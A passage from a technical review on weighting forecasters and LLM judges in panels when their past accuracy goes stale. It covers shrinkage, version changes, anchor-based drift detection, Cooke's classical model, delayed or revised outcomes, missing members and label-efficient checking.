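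Peng and colleagues partly tested this by correcting each weaker model's probabilities individually. The best corrected model matched the strongest model in 7 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, so combining two models still helped. A more direct test of credit would compare the learned weights with a plain average multiplied by a single fitted number. Both would correct the general bias, but only the learned weights could favour the more accurate model.

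Adding models beyond two helped little. At least one team of three succeeded in 12 groups, compared with 11 groups for teams of two, four or five. Larger teams bring more information but also more weights to estimate, and when models are similar, each added model brings less new information.

Precise weights can matter little. Alur and colleagues combined the AIA Forecaster with prediction-market prices using a fitted weight, and the mix scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the market alone (lower is better). The formula for the loss from a wrong weight implies that a plain average of the two would have scored about 0.107, so most of the gain came from combining the forecasts, and fitting the weight added only about 0.001.

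Equal weights do worse when a team has many weak members. In Metaculus' spring 2026 match against professional forecasters, the larger bot teams did worse than the smaller ones, and skill varied enough among the 173 bots that a simple cut-off to exclude the weaker ones helped. The organisers ranked the bots on other questions from the same season, so the test supports dropping weak bots on current evidence but doesn't show whether last season's ranking would have picked as good a team.

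### Shrinking the weights toward equality

A panel doesn't have to choose between learned and equal weights. It can use

weight = c × learned weight + (1 − c)/N,

where N is the number of members and c is between 0 and 1. This is called shrinkage. With c = 1 the panel fully trusts the track records, and with c = 0 it ignores them.

For the two forecasters above, the best value is

c = n/(n + n₀),

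where n is the number of scored cases and n₀ is the number at which learned and equal weights do equally well. Suppose n₀ is 24, and after 24 cases the learned weights are 70% and 30%. Then c is 0.5, and the panel should use 60% and 40%. If the learned weights are still the same after 216 cases, c is 0.9 and the panel should use 68% and 32%. At 24 cases, shrinking halfway gives half the expected loss of either fully learned or equal weights.

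Shrinkage also limits the harm from stale credit. If two members sometimes swap places in accuracy, shrunk weights beat equal ones as long as they give the less accurate member more weight less than (2 − c)/4 of the time. That limit is 25% for fully learned weights (c = 1) and 37.5% for weights shrunk halfway (c = 0.5).

In practice no one knows n₀, because it depends on how much the members really differ. A panel can choose c by testing values on past cases, but the results can be out of date too. The COVID-19 Hub had the same problem with θ. It could have chosen equal weights in any week, but it chose θ from the same recent weeks in which one model had been doing unusually well.

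A fixed limit on each member's weight doesn't have this weakness. In January 2022, Ray and colleagues tested limits from 10% to 100% on earlier forecasts. For cases, limits of 20% to 30% greatly improved the learned weights, mostly around the peaks of waves. For deaths, limits of 30% or more made little difference because the weights had rarely been that unequal. A 10% limit, which gives the ten chosen teams equal weights, was too strict for both. The Hub adopted a 30% limit, but the researchers warn that they chose it after seeing the results, so the gain on new forecasts may be smaller.

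The Walmart study proposes a different compromise, which uses the current forecasts as well as the track records. One version chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ wᵢ²(fᵢ − m)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)².

Here fᵢ is a member's current forecast, m is the plain mean of the forecasts, and sᵢ is the weight the member would get from its track record. The first term penalises weight on members whose forecasts are far from the others. The second keeps the weights close to those from the track records, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

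Suppose three members forecast sales of 100, 104 and 120, so the mean is 108. Their records give them weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. With λ = 100, the weights become 26%, 45% and 30%. The third member has the best record, but its weight falls because its forecast is so different from the other two. The combined forecast is 107.7, whereas the weights from the records alone would give 111.2.

In the Walmart test, a mix of six versions of this method had an error of 0.340 with five teams and 0.337 with ten, which is 2.3% and 4.7% lower than the plain mean's error. It also did better than the alternatives in a survey of professional economic forecasters whose membership changes over time. Two earlier shrinkage methods did worse than a set of correlation-based weights, which only roughly matched the plain mean in the Walmart test.

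The method protects against one kind of stale credit. If a formerly accurate member starts making forecasts far from everyone else's, it loses weight before any outcome is known. But the outlier is sometimes right, and the method would have taken weight from Karlen-pypm when it was the only model to predict the Delta wave. The method also can't detect a member that gets worse while staying close to the others, or a whole panel that gets worse together.

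### When each side wins

For yes-or-no votes, moderate differences in skill often don't matter. Judge A in the three-judge panel needs to be right 90% of the time to overrule B and C. If it were right 85% of the time, perfectly learned weights would give the same verdicts as equal weights, and noisy weights could only make them less accurate. Larger panels leave more room for improvement. With 38 judges, Li's weights beat a majority vote by 3.5 percentage points, though on a random split of the cases.

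For averaged forecasts or scores, the answer depends on how much the members differ, how many cases the panel scores, and how long the ranking lasts. A rough calculation combines all three. Suppose two members swap places every L cases, and the panel learns its weights from a window of the last W. After each swap, the weights take W cases to turn round, and during that time they lose on average 4/3 as much as equal weights. Noise adds a loss of n₀/W times that of equal weights throughout. Learned weights therefore win if

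4W/(3L) + n₀/W < 1.

With the best window, this is possible only if L is more than about 5.3 times n₀. The table converts that threshold into time for a person who answers 25 questions a year, a bot that answers 900 a year, and an AI judge with 100 labelled cases a week.

| Extra error variance of the worse member | Cases the ranking must last | Person | Bot | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,347 | 94 years | 2.6 years | 23 weeks |
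| 25% | 427 | 17 years | 6 months | 4 weeks |
| 50% | 128 | 5 years | 7 weeks | 9 days |
| 100% | 43 | 21 months | 17 days | 3 days |

These figures assume that the members fully swap places. If the ranking never changes, learned weights need only n₀ cases. For a 25% difference between two people, that is 80 questions, or about three years. Lasting skill matters so much for human forecasters because a panel could never collect results fast enough to follow a ranking that kept reversing.

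AI judges produce evidence much faster, but developers also replace them faster. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4. At 100 labelled cases a week, that leaves 700 cases between versions. If each upgrade reversed the ranking, learning weights in that time would improve on equal weights when the difference between judges was 25%, but not when it was 10%.

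## Version changes, fresh tests and context in place of a clock

An old verdict misleads a panel only if the judge, the cases or the standard of correctness has since changed. Elapsed time is a proxy for the chance of such a change.

Suppose that at each case there is a 1 in 700 chance that a developer replaces a judge's model, which is about the rate if a new version comes out every seven weeks and the panel labels 100 cases a week. Suppose also that a replacement makes all earlier verdicts worthless. The chance that a verdict from i cases ago still describes the judge is then (699/700)ⁱ, which is the weight it gets from a forgetting factor of 699/700, or about 0.9986.

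A forgetting factor is a sensible way to discount old verdicts if the only information available is how often changes happen. If the developer is known to have replaced the model 50 cases ago, the old model's verdicts should count for nothing, but the forgetting factor still gives the last of them 93% of full weight. If it is known that nothing has changed, the forgetting factor discounts good evidence unnecessarily. A panel can therefore do better than discounting by age if it has more direct information about what has changed.

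### When the version changes

The simplest rule is to cancel a member's credit when its version changes. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes this for networks of AI agents that delegate work to one another. Agents in these networks can advertise a skill but have no standard way to state how reliable they are. Under the proposal, an agent would publish its measured accuracy, the test used to measure it, its model version and an expiry date. A new version would cancel the earlier evidence and require new tests. Mittal supports the design with economic arguments but hasn't tested it.

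The rule works only if whoever runs the panel knows about the change. As Mittal notes, a provider can swap the model behind an unchanged name. The expiry date, thirty days in one example, partly protects against this, so elapsed time still serves as a safeguard. A version number can also stay the same when the prompt changes.

A new version of a model has the same name and developer as the old one, and probably much of the same training data, but it may make different mistakes. It's therefore hard to say whether the panel should treat it as a new member and cancel all its credit, or treat it as unchanged and keep it all. The panel can avoid that choice by basing the credit on how well the old version's accuracy predicts the new one's.

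Suppose the old version was right at rate p, and the accuracy of successive versions typically differs by s. If a Beta distribution describes the new version's likely accuracy, the old record is worth about

k = p(1 − p)/s² − 1

cases, however long it is. For judge A, p is 0.95. If versions typically differ by 5 percentage points, k is 0.0475/0.0025 − 1 = 18. The panel should then shrink A's record from 950 correct out of 1,000 to about 17 out of 18. A's weight starts at 2.94 as before, but new verdicts now change it quickly.

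The table gives rough estimates of how many fewer correct verdicts the three-judge panel reaches after A's upgrade than it would under the best policy. The estimates allow for luck in the new verdicts. With no old record, A's record starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

| Old record kept | Loss if the new A is right 60% of the time | Loss if it is still right 95% of the time |
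|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 31 | 0 |
| 18 cases | 1 | 0.1 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

Keeping the whole record is the only choice here that causes a large loss. Starting with no record loses little because an accurate judge soon regains its weight, and a majority vote does nearly as well in the meantime. But these estimates assume that the panel checks every verdict. If it checks one in 50, all the losses are about 50 times as large, and the difference between carrying over 18 cases and none starts to matter.

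Estimating s is hard because it takes several upgrades, and s can differ between tasks. The new Mistral got worse at scoring research proposals but could still judge code, so a panel should carry over less of a judge's record on proposals than on code.

### Detecting a change in the judge

If nobody announces a change, the panel can look for signs of one. But a judge's scores may fall either because the judge has become stricter or because the answers have got worse, and only the first is a reason to doubt the judge's record. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two causes when a company uses an LLM judge to monitor its own AI product.

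1. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. These are the anchors. It records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.
2. While the product runs, the current judge regularly re-scores a randomly chosen anchor. In the main experiments there were 200 anchors, and the judge re-scored one for every five new items.
3. A statistical test places imaginary bets that the gap has changed. It starts with a stake of 1, and each re-scored anchor makes the stake grow or shrink.
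4. A second test of the same kind looks for a fall in the quality of the product's new answers.
5. If only the second test raises an alarm, the method blames the product. If the anchor test raises one, the method blames the judge, unless the product alarm came first by more than a set number of items, called the guard window.

A change in the product can't affect the anchors, because their content and human scores never change. If the anchor test raises a true alarm, the judge must have changed.

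The bets keep false alarms rare. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, so the expected stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. With five scoring criteria and two directions of change, there are ten bets, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 is at most 10%. This holds however long the company runs the test and however often it checks the result.

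When Li repeated an ordinary significance test after every re-scored anchor, it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test.

The guarantee is only that, if just the product has changed, the chance of blaming the judge is at most 10%. The conclusion of *Who Drifted* instead describes it as a limit on blaming the product for a change in the judge, but the proof doesn't cover that mistake. That mistake happens whenever the product test raises its alarm too far ahead of the anchor test.

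Li tested the method on 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most scores slightly, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected this change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items, or 100 re-scored anchors.

A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, because it lowered the scores and made the product look worse. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. With a window of 50, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of the 120 chatbot streams.

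Re-scoring the anchors costs about a fifth as much as having the judge score every new item. Using too few anchors, or re-scoring them too rarely, can cause the method to attribute a change in the judge to the product. With 50 anchors and one re-score for every 20 items, this happened in 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge.

A panel could run the anchor test on each of its members and shrink a member's record only after an alarm. Between alarms it would keep every case, avoiding the noise that a forgetting factor adds. But a gradual decline might go on for a long time before setting off an alarm.

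The test also measures only the average gap, so it can miss a judge that has become useless without becoming stricter or more lenient. The new Mistral gave nearly every proposal the same score, and if that score had been close to the old version's average, the average gap would barely have changed. For weighting a panel, it would be better to bet on how often the judge is right or on how large its errors are.

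The anchors also cover all topics together, so a change that affects only code, for example, is harder to detect. If the company revises its guidelines, the anchors' human scores are out of date until people re-score them.

### Cooke's classical model

A panel can also ignore old records and test its members again. Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in a 1991 book, does this for human experts. It is used for questions that data can't yet answer, such as how much the ice sheets will add to sea levels. Each expert also answers about ten test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers or will learn them soon, but the experts don't know them. The weights depend only on how well the experts answer these test questions, so they reflect accuracy measured at the time of the forecasts.

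For each quantity, an expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit those percentages. According to Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, it is the p-value of a test based on

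T = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in range i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. Suppose there are ten questions. If five true values fall in each of the two middle ranges, T is 2.1 and the score is 0.55. If three are too low, three are too high and only four fall in the middle, T is 15.0 and the score is 0.0018.

The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It averages Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ) over the questions, where rᵢ is the fraction of the plausible span that range i covers. On a span from 0 to 100, an expert scores 0.23 for giving 20, 50 and 80, and 1.15 for giving 40, 50 and 60.

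An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the organisers choose the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the test questions. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. Even without a cut-off, the cautious, well-calibrated expert in these examples would get about 60 times the weight of the overconfident one.

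Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding". Organisers need to find relevant questions whose answers the experts can't look up.

### Do Cooke's weights beat equal weights?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that an early comparison of 45 studies tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. This favours the learned weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, review attempts at a fairer test.

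Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated Cooke's weights, and tested them on the removed question. They beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but it disappeared when they expanded the sample to 40.

Cooke objects that removing one question biases the test against learned weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads half the time. If the weights are proportional to how well each expert's probability fits the tosses, both experts get the same weight. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The panel then gives the removed tail, which it has to predict, only a 32% chance, instead of the 50% it would give with all the data.

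Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Cooke's weights beat equal weights 26 times, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries.

But the advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the learned weights had a worse calibration score than equal weights, but their information score was about twice as high. In a study with ten questions, only two were left for testing, too few to show reliably that a panel's ranges were too narrow. Colson and Cooke argue that this affects both methods equally, but it probably favors the learned weights, because their ranges are narrower. The result is good evidence that Cooke's weights give more precise forecasts, but weaker evidence that people can trust that precision.

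Researchers widely agree that experts need testing. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those 33 studies were statistically accurate. Researchers disagree about whether ten questions are enough to set weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that Bolger and Rowe think ten is too few and estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

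Related test questions may also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If ten questions are about the same indicator in ten regions, one unexpected shock can make a well-calibrated expert wrong on all of them. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three studies provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Testing a panel of AI judges on 100 cases written from a few templates would create the same problem.

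### How many labelled cases an AI judge needs

AI judges are easier to retest because they can mark hundreds of cases in minutes. Most of the effort goes into getting people to label the cases.

Suppose a company has updated judge B, and the panel wants to know whether B is still right 75% of the time or has dropped to 60%. If it allows a 5% risk of a mistake either way, it needs about

n = [1.645 × (√(0.75 × 0.25) + √(0.60 × 0.40))/0.15]² = 102

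cases, with a pass mark of 68%. The number depends heavily on the size of the change.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 95% and 60% | 14 |
| 75% and 60% | about 100 |
| 75% and 70% | about 860 |

So the panel could have caught A's fall with a test of 14 cases and a pass mark of 12.

Checking the result after every case reduces the number of labels needed. To tell whether a judge's accuracy is 75% or 60%, the panel can add ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.22 to a running total for each correct verdict and subtract ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for each error. It stops when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94. This keeps the risk of a wrong conclusion at about 5% and takes about 50 cases on average.

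Comparing two judges takes more cases, because luck affects both records. If one is right 75% of the time and the other 60%, and they err independently, it takes about 150 cases to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. All the judges can mark the same cases, so adding judges doesn't require more labels. Netflix's weekly relabelled sample would be enough to test a whole panel for a drop from 75% to 60%.

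The labels also need to cover both right and wrong answers, since a judge can be much better at recognizing one than the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* addresses a related problem, using an imperfect judge to estimate what share of a model's answers are right. It suggests starting with about ten labels of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. In one example, about 200 labels narrow the uncertainty range for that share to less than 10 percentage points.

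Singh and colleagues showed that a test can overrate a judge that has already seen the cases. Whoever runs a panel has to keep finding new cases, because a reused test may measure the judges' memory.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts Cooke's idea to language models. Each model's weight rises exponentially with its average log score on test questions from the same subject, instead of depending on Cooke's two scores. In a panel of seven models of varying quality, this gave 87.8% accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 83.8% for a plain average. The best single model got 88.0%, so the weights mostly kept weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy. The experiment split the questions at random and kept the models fixed, so it shows that tests can identify good members but not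 how often a panel should repeat the tests.

### Weighting old cases by similarity

Even a recent test reveals little about a judge's accuracy on subjects the test didn't cover. Tekin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* that weights fitted to one task can become invalid when the task changes. Their system instead learns to choose a small group of models for each question.

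Suppose a judge was right on 180 of 200 maths cases last year and on 30 of 50 legal cases last month. A new maths case comes in. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, the judge's recorded accuracy is about 71%, because the recent legal cases count more than the maths cases. If the judge hasn't changed, the maths record is much more relevant, and the judge should get a weight of 2.20, based on 90% accuracy, instead of 0.88.

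The drawback of using separate weights for each subject is that each subject has a shorter record. With five test questions per subject, Zheng and Zhang got 85.9% accuracy from separate weights and 86.5% from a single set of weights. With 50 questions per subject, separate weights did better, at 87.4% compared with 86.8%.

The formula for carrying over a record between versions also works between subjects. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time overall, and its accuracy typically differs between subjects by 10 percentage points. Its overall record then counts as about 18 cases in a new subject. If it gets 9 of its first 10 legal cases right, its estimated accuracy on legal cases is (9 + 13.5)/(10 + 18) = 80%. As more legal cases come in, the overall record matters less.

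Separate weights for each subject help most when a member is bad at only one subject. Zheng and Zhang added five simulated members to a panel of three real models and made some of the simulated ones confidently wrong about economics but reliable elsewhere. The panel got 88.9% of the economics questions right with separate weights, compared with 84.7% with a single set. A single set can't reduce those members' influence on economics to zero without also losing their help on other subjects.

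### Predicting who will do well next

Other conditions that affect accuracy may not be as easy to label as subjects are. In *Context-Aware Inference via Performance Forecasting in Decentralized Learning Networks*, Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2025) train a second layer of models to predict how well each panel member will do under current conditions. They all work at the Allora Foundation, which builds the network they study, so they have an interest in the method's success.

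On the Allora network, many independent models predict the same quantity, such as a price. The network's ordinary weights use the exponential forgetting that Kruijssen and colleagues studied, with a memory length of ten rounds.

The new method usually trains a separate program for each member on its last 1,000 rounds. The program predicts how well the member will do next from inputs that include its recent results, its current prediction and market data. The network then gives more weight to members expected to do better.

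Pfeffer and colleagues first tested this on simulated prices that switched between rising, falling and flat periods, with the rising and falling ones lasting about five rounds. Three of the ten members were each good in one kind of period, and the other seven were never reliably good. The average logarithm of the error was 0.57 with the new method and 1.09 with the ordinary weights. With the ordinary weights, a period was often nearly over before the right member had gained much weight.

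This simulation suited the method, because each member's strength depended on a pattern that the programs could learn. The gains were smaller on real data from June 2025, when six members predicted the price of the cryptocurrency ether every five minutes. Versions that predicted a member's performance relative to the others generally beat the ordinary weights when each member had its own program, while versions that predicted the size of a member's error often didn't. The programs were also better at predicting when a member would do badly than when it would do well.

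The second layer can go stale too. One of the better versions did worse when trained on 3,000 or 5,000 past rounds than when trained on 1,000. Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that members, or the network as a whole, had changed over the longer period. A system that learns when each member does well therefore still needs to discount old evidence, though this learning can greatly change which evidence is worth keeping.

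### Conditions that come back

Time decay does worst when conditions recur. Suppose a member scores 1 in every tenth round and 0 in the others. An exponential average with a forgetting factor of 0.9 is about 0.15 just after a good round. By the start of the next good round it has fallen to about 0.06, so the member has the least credit going into the rounds where it does best.

Pfeffer and colleagues simulated such a member, with some random variation added. A program that looked for repeating patterns predicted its performance with a typical error of 0.33. Without the pattern search, the program relied mostly on moving averages and missed the good rounds, so its typical error was 0.47.

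Forecasts of less frequent events need a longer track record. If a forecaster is unusually good on elections, and a major one comes every four years, a three-year window will discard the forecaster's record on the last major election before the next one. Keeping a separate record for elections solves this, as long as the forecaster's skill has lasted.

The COVID-19 forecasts show how hard it can be to learn from conditions that recur only a few times. In principle, the Hub could have trusted Karlen-pypm when cases began to rise and distrusted it as growth slowed, but it had seen only a few waves and couldn't be sure when one would peak.

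## Late, scarce and missing feedback

So far, the three-judge panel has learned the right answer to each case before judging the next. Real panels often wait months for an outcome, learn it for only some cases, or never learn it.

### Scores that describe an old model

A forecast has two dates, when it was made and when it could first be scored. Suppose questions take six months to resolve, and a developer replaces a bot's model every four months. The forecasts of a model that starts on 1 January begin to resolve on 1 July, two months after its successor took over. Its last forecasts resolve at the end of October, when a third model has been running for two months. The panel therefore never has a score for the model it is using.

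A decay rule should count from the day of the forecast, because the score measures the model that existed then. Counting from the scoring date distorts a member's recorded accuracy when delays differ, as they usually do. Suppose the half-life is three months and two scores arrive today, one for a forecast from last month and one for a forecast from a year ago. Counting from the scoring date gives both a weight of 1, while counting from the forecast date gives them 0.79 and 0.06. If every question took six months to resolve, the start date wouldn't affect recorded accuracy, because changing it would multiply every weight by the same factor. Counting from the scoring date would still make the panel too confident in the record.

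If the panel knows when the model changed, it can limit how many cases an old record is worth, as with any upgrade. When feedback is late, the newest scores sometimes come from two models ago. If accuracy changes independently at each upgrade, a record that old is worth about half as many cases as one from the previous model. The panel can get fresher evidence by adding questions that resolve within weeks. It can also run the new model on questions that resolved after its training data ended, as long as the model can't look up the answers.

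Some questions resolve early, and this can bias the record. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen within six months, and 30 of the events happen, spread evenly over that time. After three months, 15 questions have resolved, all as yes. A forecaster who always says 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.16 so far, and one who always says 0.3 has 0.49. Once all 100 have resolved, the scores are 0.30 and 0.21, which puts the second forecaster ahead. The panel can avoid this bias by scoring no question before its deadline, but that adds to the delay. Statistical corrections model how long outcomes take to arrive. *DT-GOL* (2026) warns that these corrections become less reliable when conditions are also changing.

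### Weights that wait for the first losses

Hedge needs little change to work with late results. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025), a paper on choosing among small models that draft text for a larger one, describes a version that queues losses as they arrive and processes them one at a time. A loss has no effect on the weights until it arrives.

Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, show the harm that delayed feedback can do. Their panel combined an unchanging forecasting model with "correctors", which adjust its forecasts. One corrector stayed fixed after its initial training, and another kept learning from new outcomes. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so the panel could score it only 96 steps later.

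In one test on exchange rates, the panel initially split its weight equally between the original model and the learning corrector. The corrector alone had a squared error 65% higher than the original model's. The panel kept this split until the first losses arrived at step 96, and removed the last of the corrector's weight between steps 144 and 156. Over the whole test, the panel's error was 5.8% higher than the original model's.

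The researchers fixed this with a warm start. They replayed the same Hedge updates on 296 earlier forecasts with known outcomes, which they hadn't used to train the correctors, and began the test with the resulting weights. The bad corrector therefore started with almost no weight, and the panel matched the original model. Across 28 combinations of dataset and model, a warm-started panel with both correctors had 4.0% less error than the original model on average, and 0.15% more in the worst case. Equal weights gave 1.5% less error on average and 9.1% more in the worst case.

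But a warm start is also credit from the past, so it can be stale. The researchers added another simple corrector to the panel forecasting Danish electricity demand. It started with 60% of the weight because it had done well on the earlier data, but it did badly in the test. Its weight averaged only 0.4% over the whole test, yet the panel's error still rose by 5% because of the forecasts made before the first losses arrived.

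Members that learn quickly cause a different problem. Kim and colleagues added a member whose parameters changed a lot during the 96-step delay, so the panel was scoring an outdated version of it. On one dataset, the panel did worse than every member. This can happen if two members alternate each month as the better one and the scores arrive a month late. The panel then always gives more weight to last month's better member, which is now the worse one. Slowing the new member's learning tenfold removed the harm, though they chose that speed after seeing the test results.

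More responsive weighting rules didn't solve the problem of delay. On the same forecasts, fixed share with a share of 0.01 did 1.4 percentage points worse than Hedge. A rule that tunes its own learning rates roughly matched Hedge at first, but fell behind when the outcomes took another 30 days to arrive. It had concentrated on recent evidence, which the delay had made stale.

The mathematical guarantees also weaken. With a fixed delay of d cases, Hedge's bound is roughly what it would be for a stream d times as long. If every result arrives 100 cases late, the bound for three judges and 2,000 cases grows about tenfold, from 47 errors to 470, nearly a quarter of all the cases. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) proves guarantees for every stretch of cases under delayed feedback. An earlier guarantee of this type depended on the longest delay in the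 entire run, so one very late outcome could weaken it for every stretch.

### Outcomes that change

Some outcomes are reported quickly but revised later. European grid operators report electricity demand within an hour and publish settled figures up to three months later. Kim and colleagues combined the operators' forecasts with correctors in seven zones, and compared learning from the early figures with learning from the settled ones. For three of the zones, the table shows the change in squared error relative to the operator's forecast.

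| Zone | Average revision | Learned from and scored on early figures | Learned from early figures, scored on settled ones | Learned from settled figures 30 days late, scored on settled ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −57% | −53% | −47% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | −0.5% | +0.4% | −11% |
| Italy | 9.4% | −10% | +6% | −50% |

In Italy, waiting a month for the settled figures worked far better than learning immediately from inaccurate early ones. In Hungary, the early figures were nearly right, so waiting only delayed the learning. When scored on settled figures, the panel that learned from early figures beat the operator's forecast in four of the seven zones, and the panel that waited beat it in all seven.

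Better weights alone couldn't have fixed the Italian result, because all the members were off in the same direction. An error that every member shares carries over in full to any weighted average. Waiting helped largely because the correctors themselves then learned from the settled figures.

Figures that are later revised can also give credit to the wrong member. Suppose a report puts demand at 95 and a later one corrects it to 100. Until the correction, a member that forecast 95 looks perfect and one that forecast 100 looks wrong. The panel should then rescore the old forecasts instead of adding new cases. With a forgetting factor g, if a verdict counted as correct i cases ago turns out to be wrong, the panel only has to subtract gⁱ from the member's correct total.

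### Members that answer only some cases

A judge may decline a case, or a bot may go offline for a week. Counting these gaps as errors can badly distort a member's weight. Suppose judge A answers 40% of cases and is right on 95% of those. If the panel counts the missing answers as errors, A's record is 38% and its log-odds weight is −0.49. The panel then counts each of A's votes as a vote for the opposite side.

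Vitali and Pinson (2025), in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, designed a market that handles absences without this mistake. When a forecaster is absent, the market temporarily divides that forecaster's weight among those present, and it learns from past sessions how to do so. The forecaster gets its weight back when it returns.

The market was tested on nine models that forecast Belgian offshore wind power, with forecasts removed at random. With up to 25% missing, the panel's error was within 3% of its error with none missing. With 50% missing, it was 3% to 7% higher but still lower than the best single model's. With 75% missing, the panel did worse than the best single model.

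The market does count absences as zeros when it pays forecasters. In the wind test, 70% of the pay depended on a long-term score with a forgetting factor of 0.989 per day. Thirty missed days would cut a score of 0.97 to 0.70. That makes sense for rewarding participation, but a panel that used this score for its weights would treat a forecaster who took a month off as inaccurate.

Leaving the record alone also causes trouble if the absence is long, because the developer may have replaced the model, and forgetting alone doesn't change an idle member's recorded accuracy. A better approach is to let the old evidence fade and move the estimate toward a typical member's accuracy. Suppose A has 47.5 correct verdicts out of 50 discounted cases, and the panel adds ten imaginary cases at a typical accuracy of 75%. A's estimated accuracy is then 92%. After A misses 100 cases with a forgetting factor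 of 0.98, it has 6.3 correct out of 6.6, and the same ten imaginary cases bring its estimate to 83%. A returns with some credit, but new verdicts can quickly change it.

All this assumes that a judge's absences are unrelated to how hard the cases are. A judge that declines hard cases will look better than one that answers everything, so a panel should compare the two only on cases that both answered.

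### Choosing which verdicts to check

When people can label only a few cases, checking the verdicts that seem most doubtful catches many errors but makes a judge's record look worse than it should. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) avoids this bias by adding random checks. Its system picks one of several cheap AI verifiers for each answer. If the verifier's confidence is low, the system pays to find out whether the answer is correct. If the confidence is high, the system accepts the verifier's decision but, with a small probability, still pays for a check. It then divides each result by the probability of having checked it.

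Suppose a judge is right on 120 of 200 doubtful cases and 720 of 800 confident ones, or 84% overall. The panel checks all the doubtful cases and a random 5% of the confident ones, which is 40 cases, and the judge is right on about 36 of them. Counting every checked case equally gives 156 right out of 240, or 65%. Weighting each checked case by 1 divided by its probability of being checked makes each confident case count 20 times, which gives 840 out of 1,000, or 84%.

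The corrected figure is right on average but noisy, because 40 checks represent 800 cases. Its standard error is 3.9 points, compared with 2.4 points for 240 checks chosen at random. Random checking is therefore better for measuring judges, although checking doubtful cases catches more errors.

Hajihashemi and Shen prove that their system does nearly as well as the best single verifier over the whole run. As with Hedge, this doesn't ensure that a verifier loses its weight soon after it gets worse.

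Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study a router that can make only m checks over T prompts. At regular intervals, it chooses from all earlier prompts and checks the one that adds the most information, roughly the one least like those already checked. The bound on its total loss is proportional to T/√m, so halving the bound takes four times as many checks. But the method assumes that each model's quality on a given type of prompt never changes. After a model is upgraded, its earlier answers reflect the old version, so the router would have to run those prompts again to assess the new one.

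In tests of the Beta-based aggregator, Li found that using a limited number of labels to calibrate the whole panel usually helped more than using them to pick out the most accurate judges.

### Scoring members by agreement

For some tasks, such as grading essays, the right answers never become available. The panel may then score each member by how often that member agrees with the panel's verdict, which can make stale credit permanent.

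Suppose A gained enough weight early on, when labels were available, to decide every verdict of the three-judge panel, and the panel has scored its members against its own verdicts for the 1,000 cases since. The panel therefore scores A as 100% right. As long as A is right 95% of the time and B 75%, they agree on 72.5% of cases (both right on 71.25% and both wrong on 1.25%), so the panel scores B as 72.5% right.

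Then A's accuracy falls to 60%. The panel still scores A as 100% right, but B now agrees with A on only 55% of cases. A's decline therefore lowers the weights of B and C, whose log-odds weights both drop from 0.97 toward 0.20. A never loses control here, whereas with true labels it would do so after about 167 cases.

Forgetting makes this worse. B's measured agreement takes 1,000 cases to fall halfway from 72.5% to 55% with the full record, but 34 cases with a forgetting factor of 0.98.

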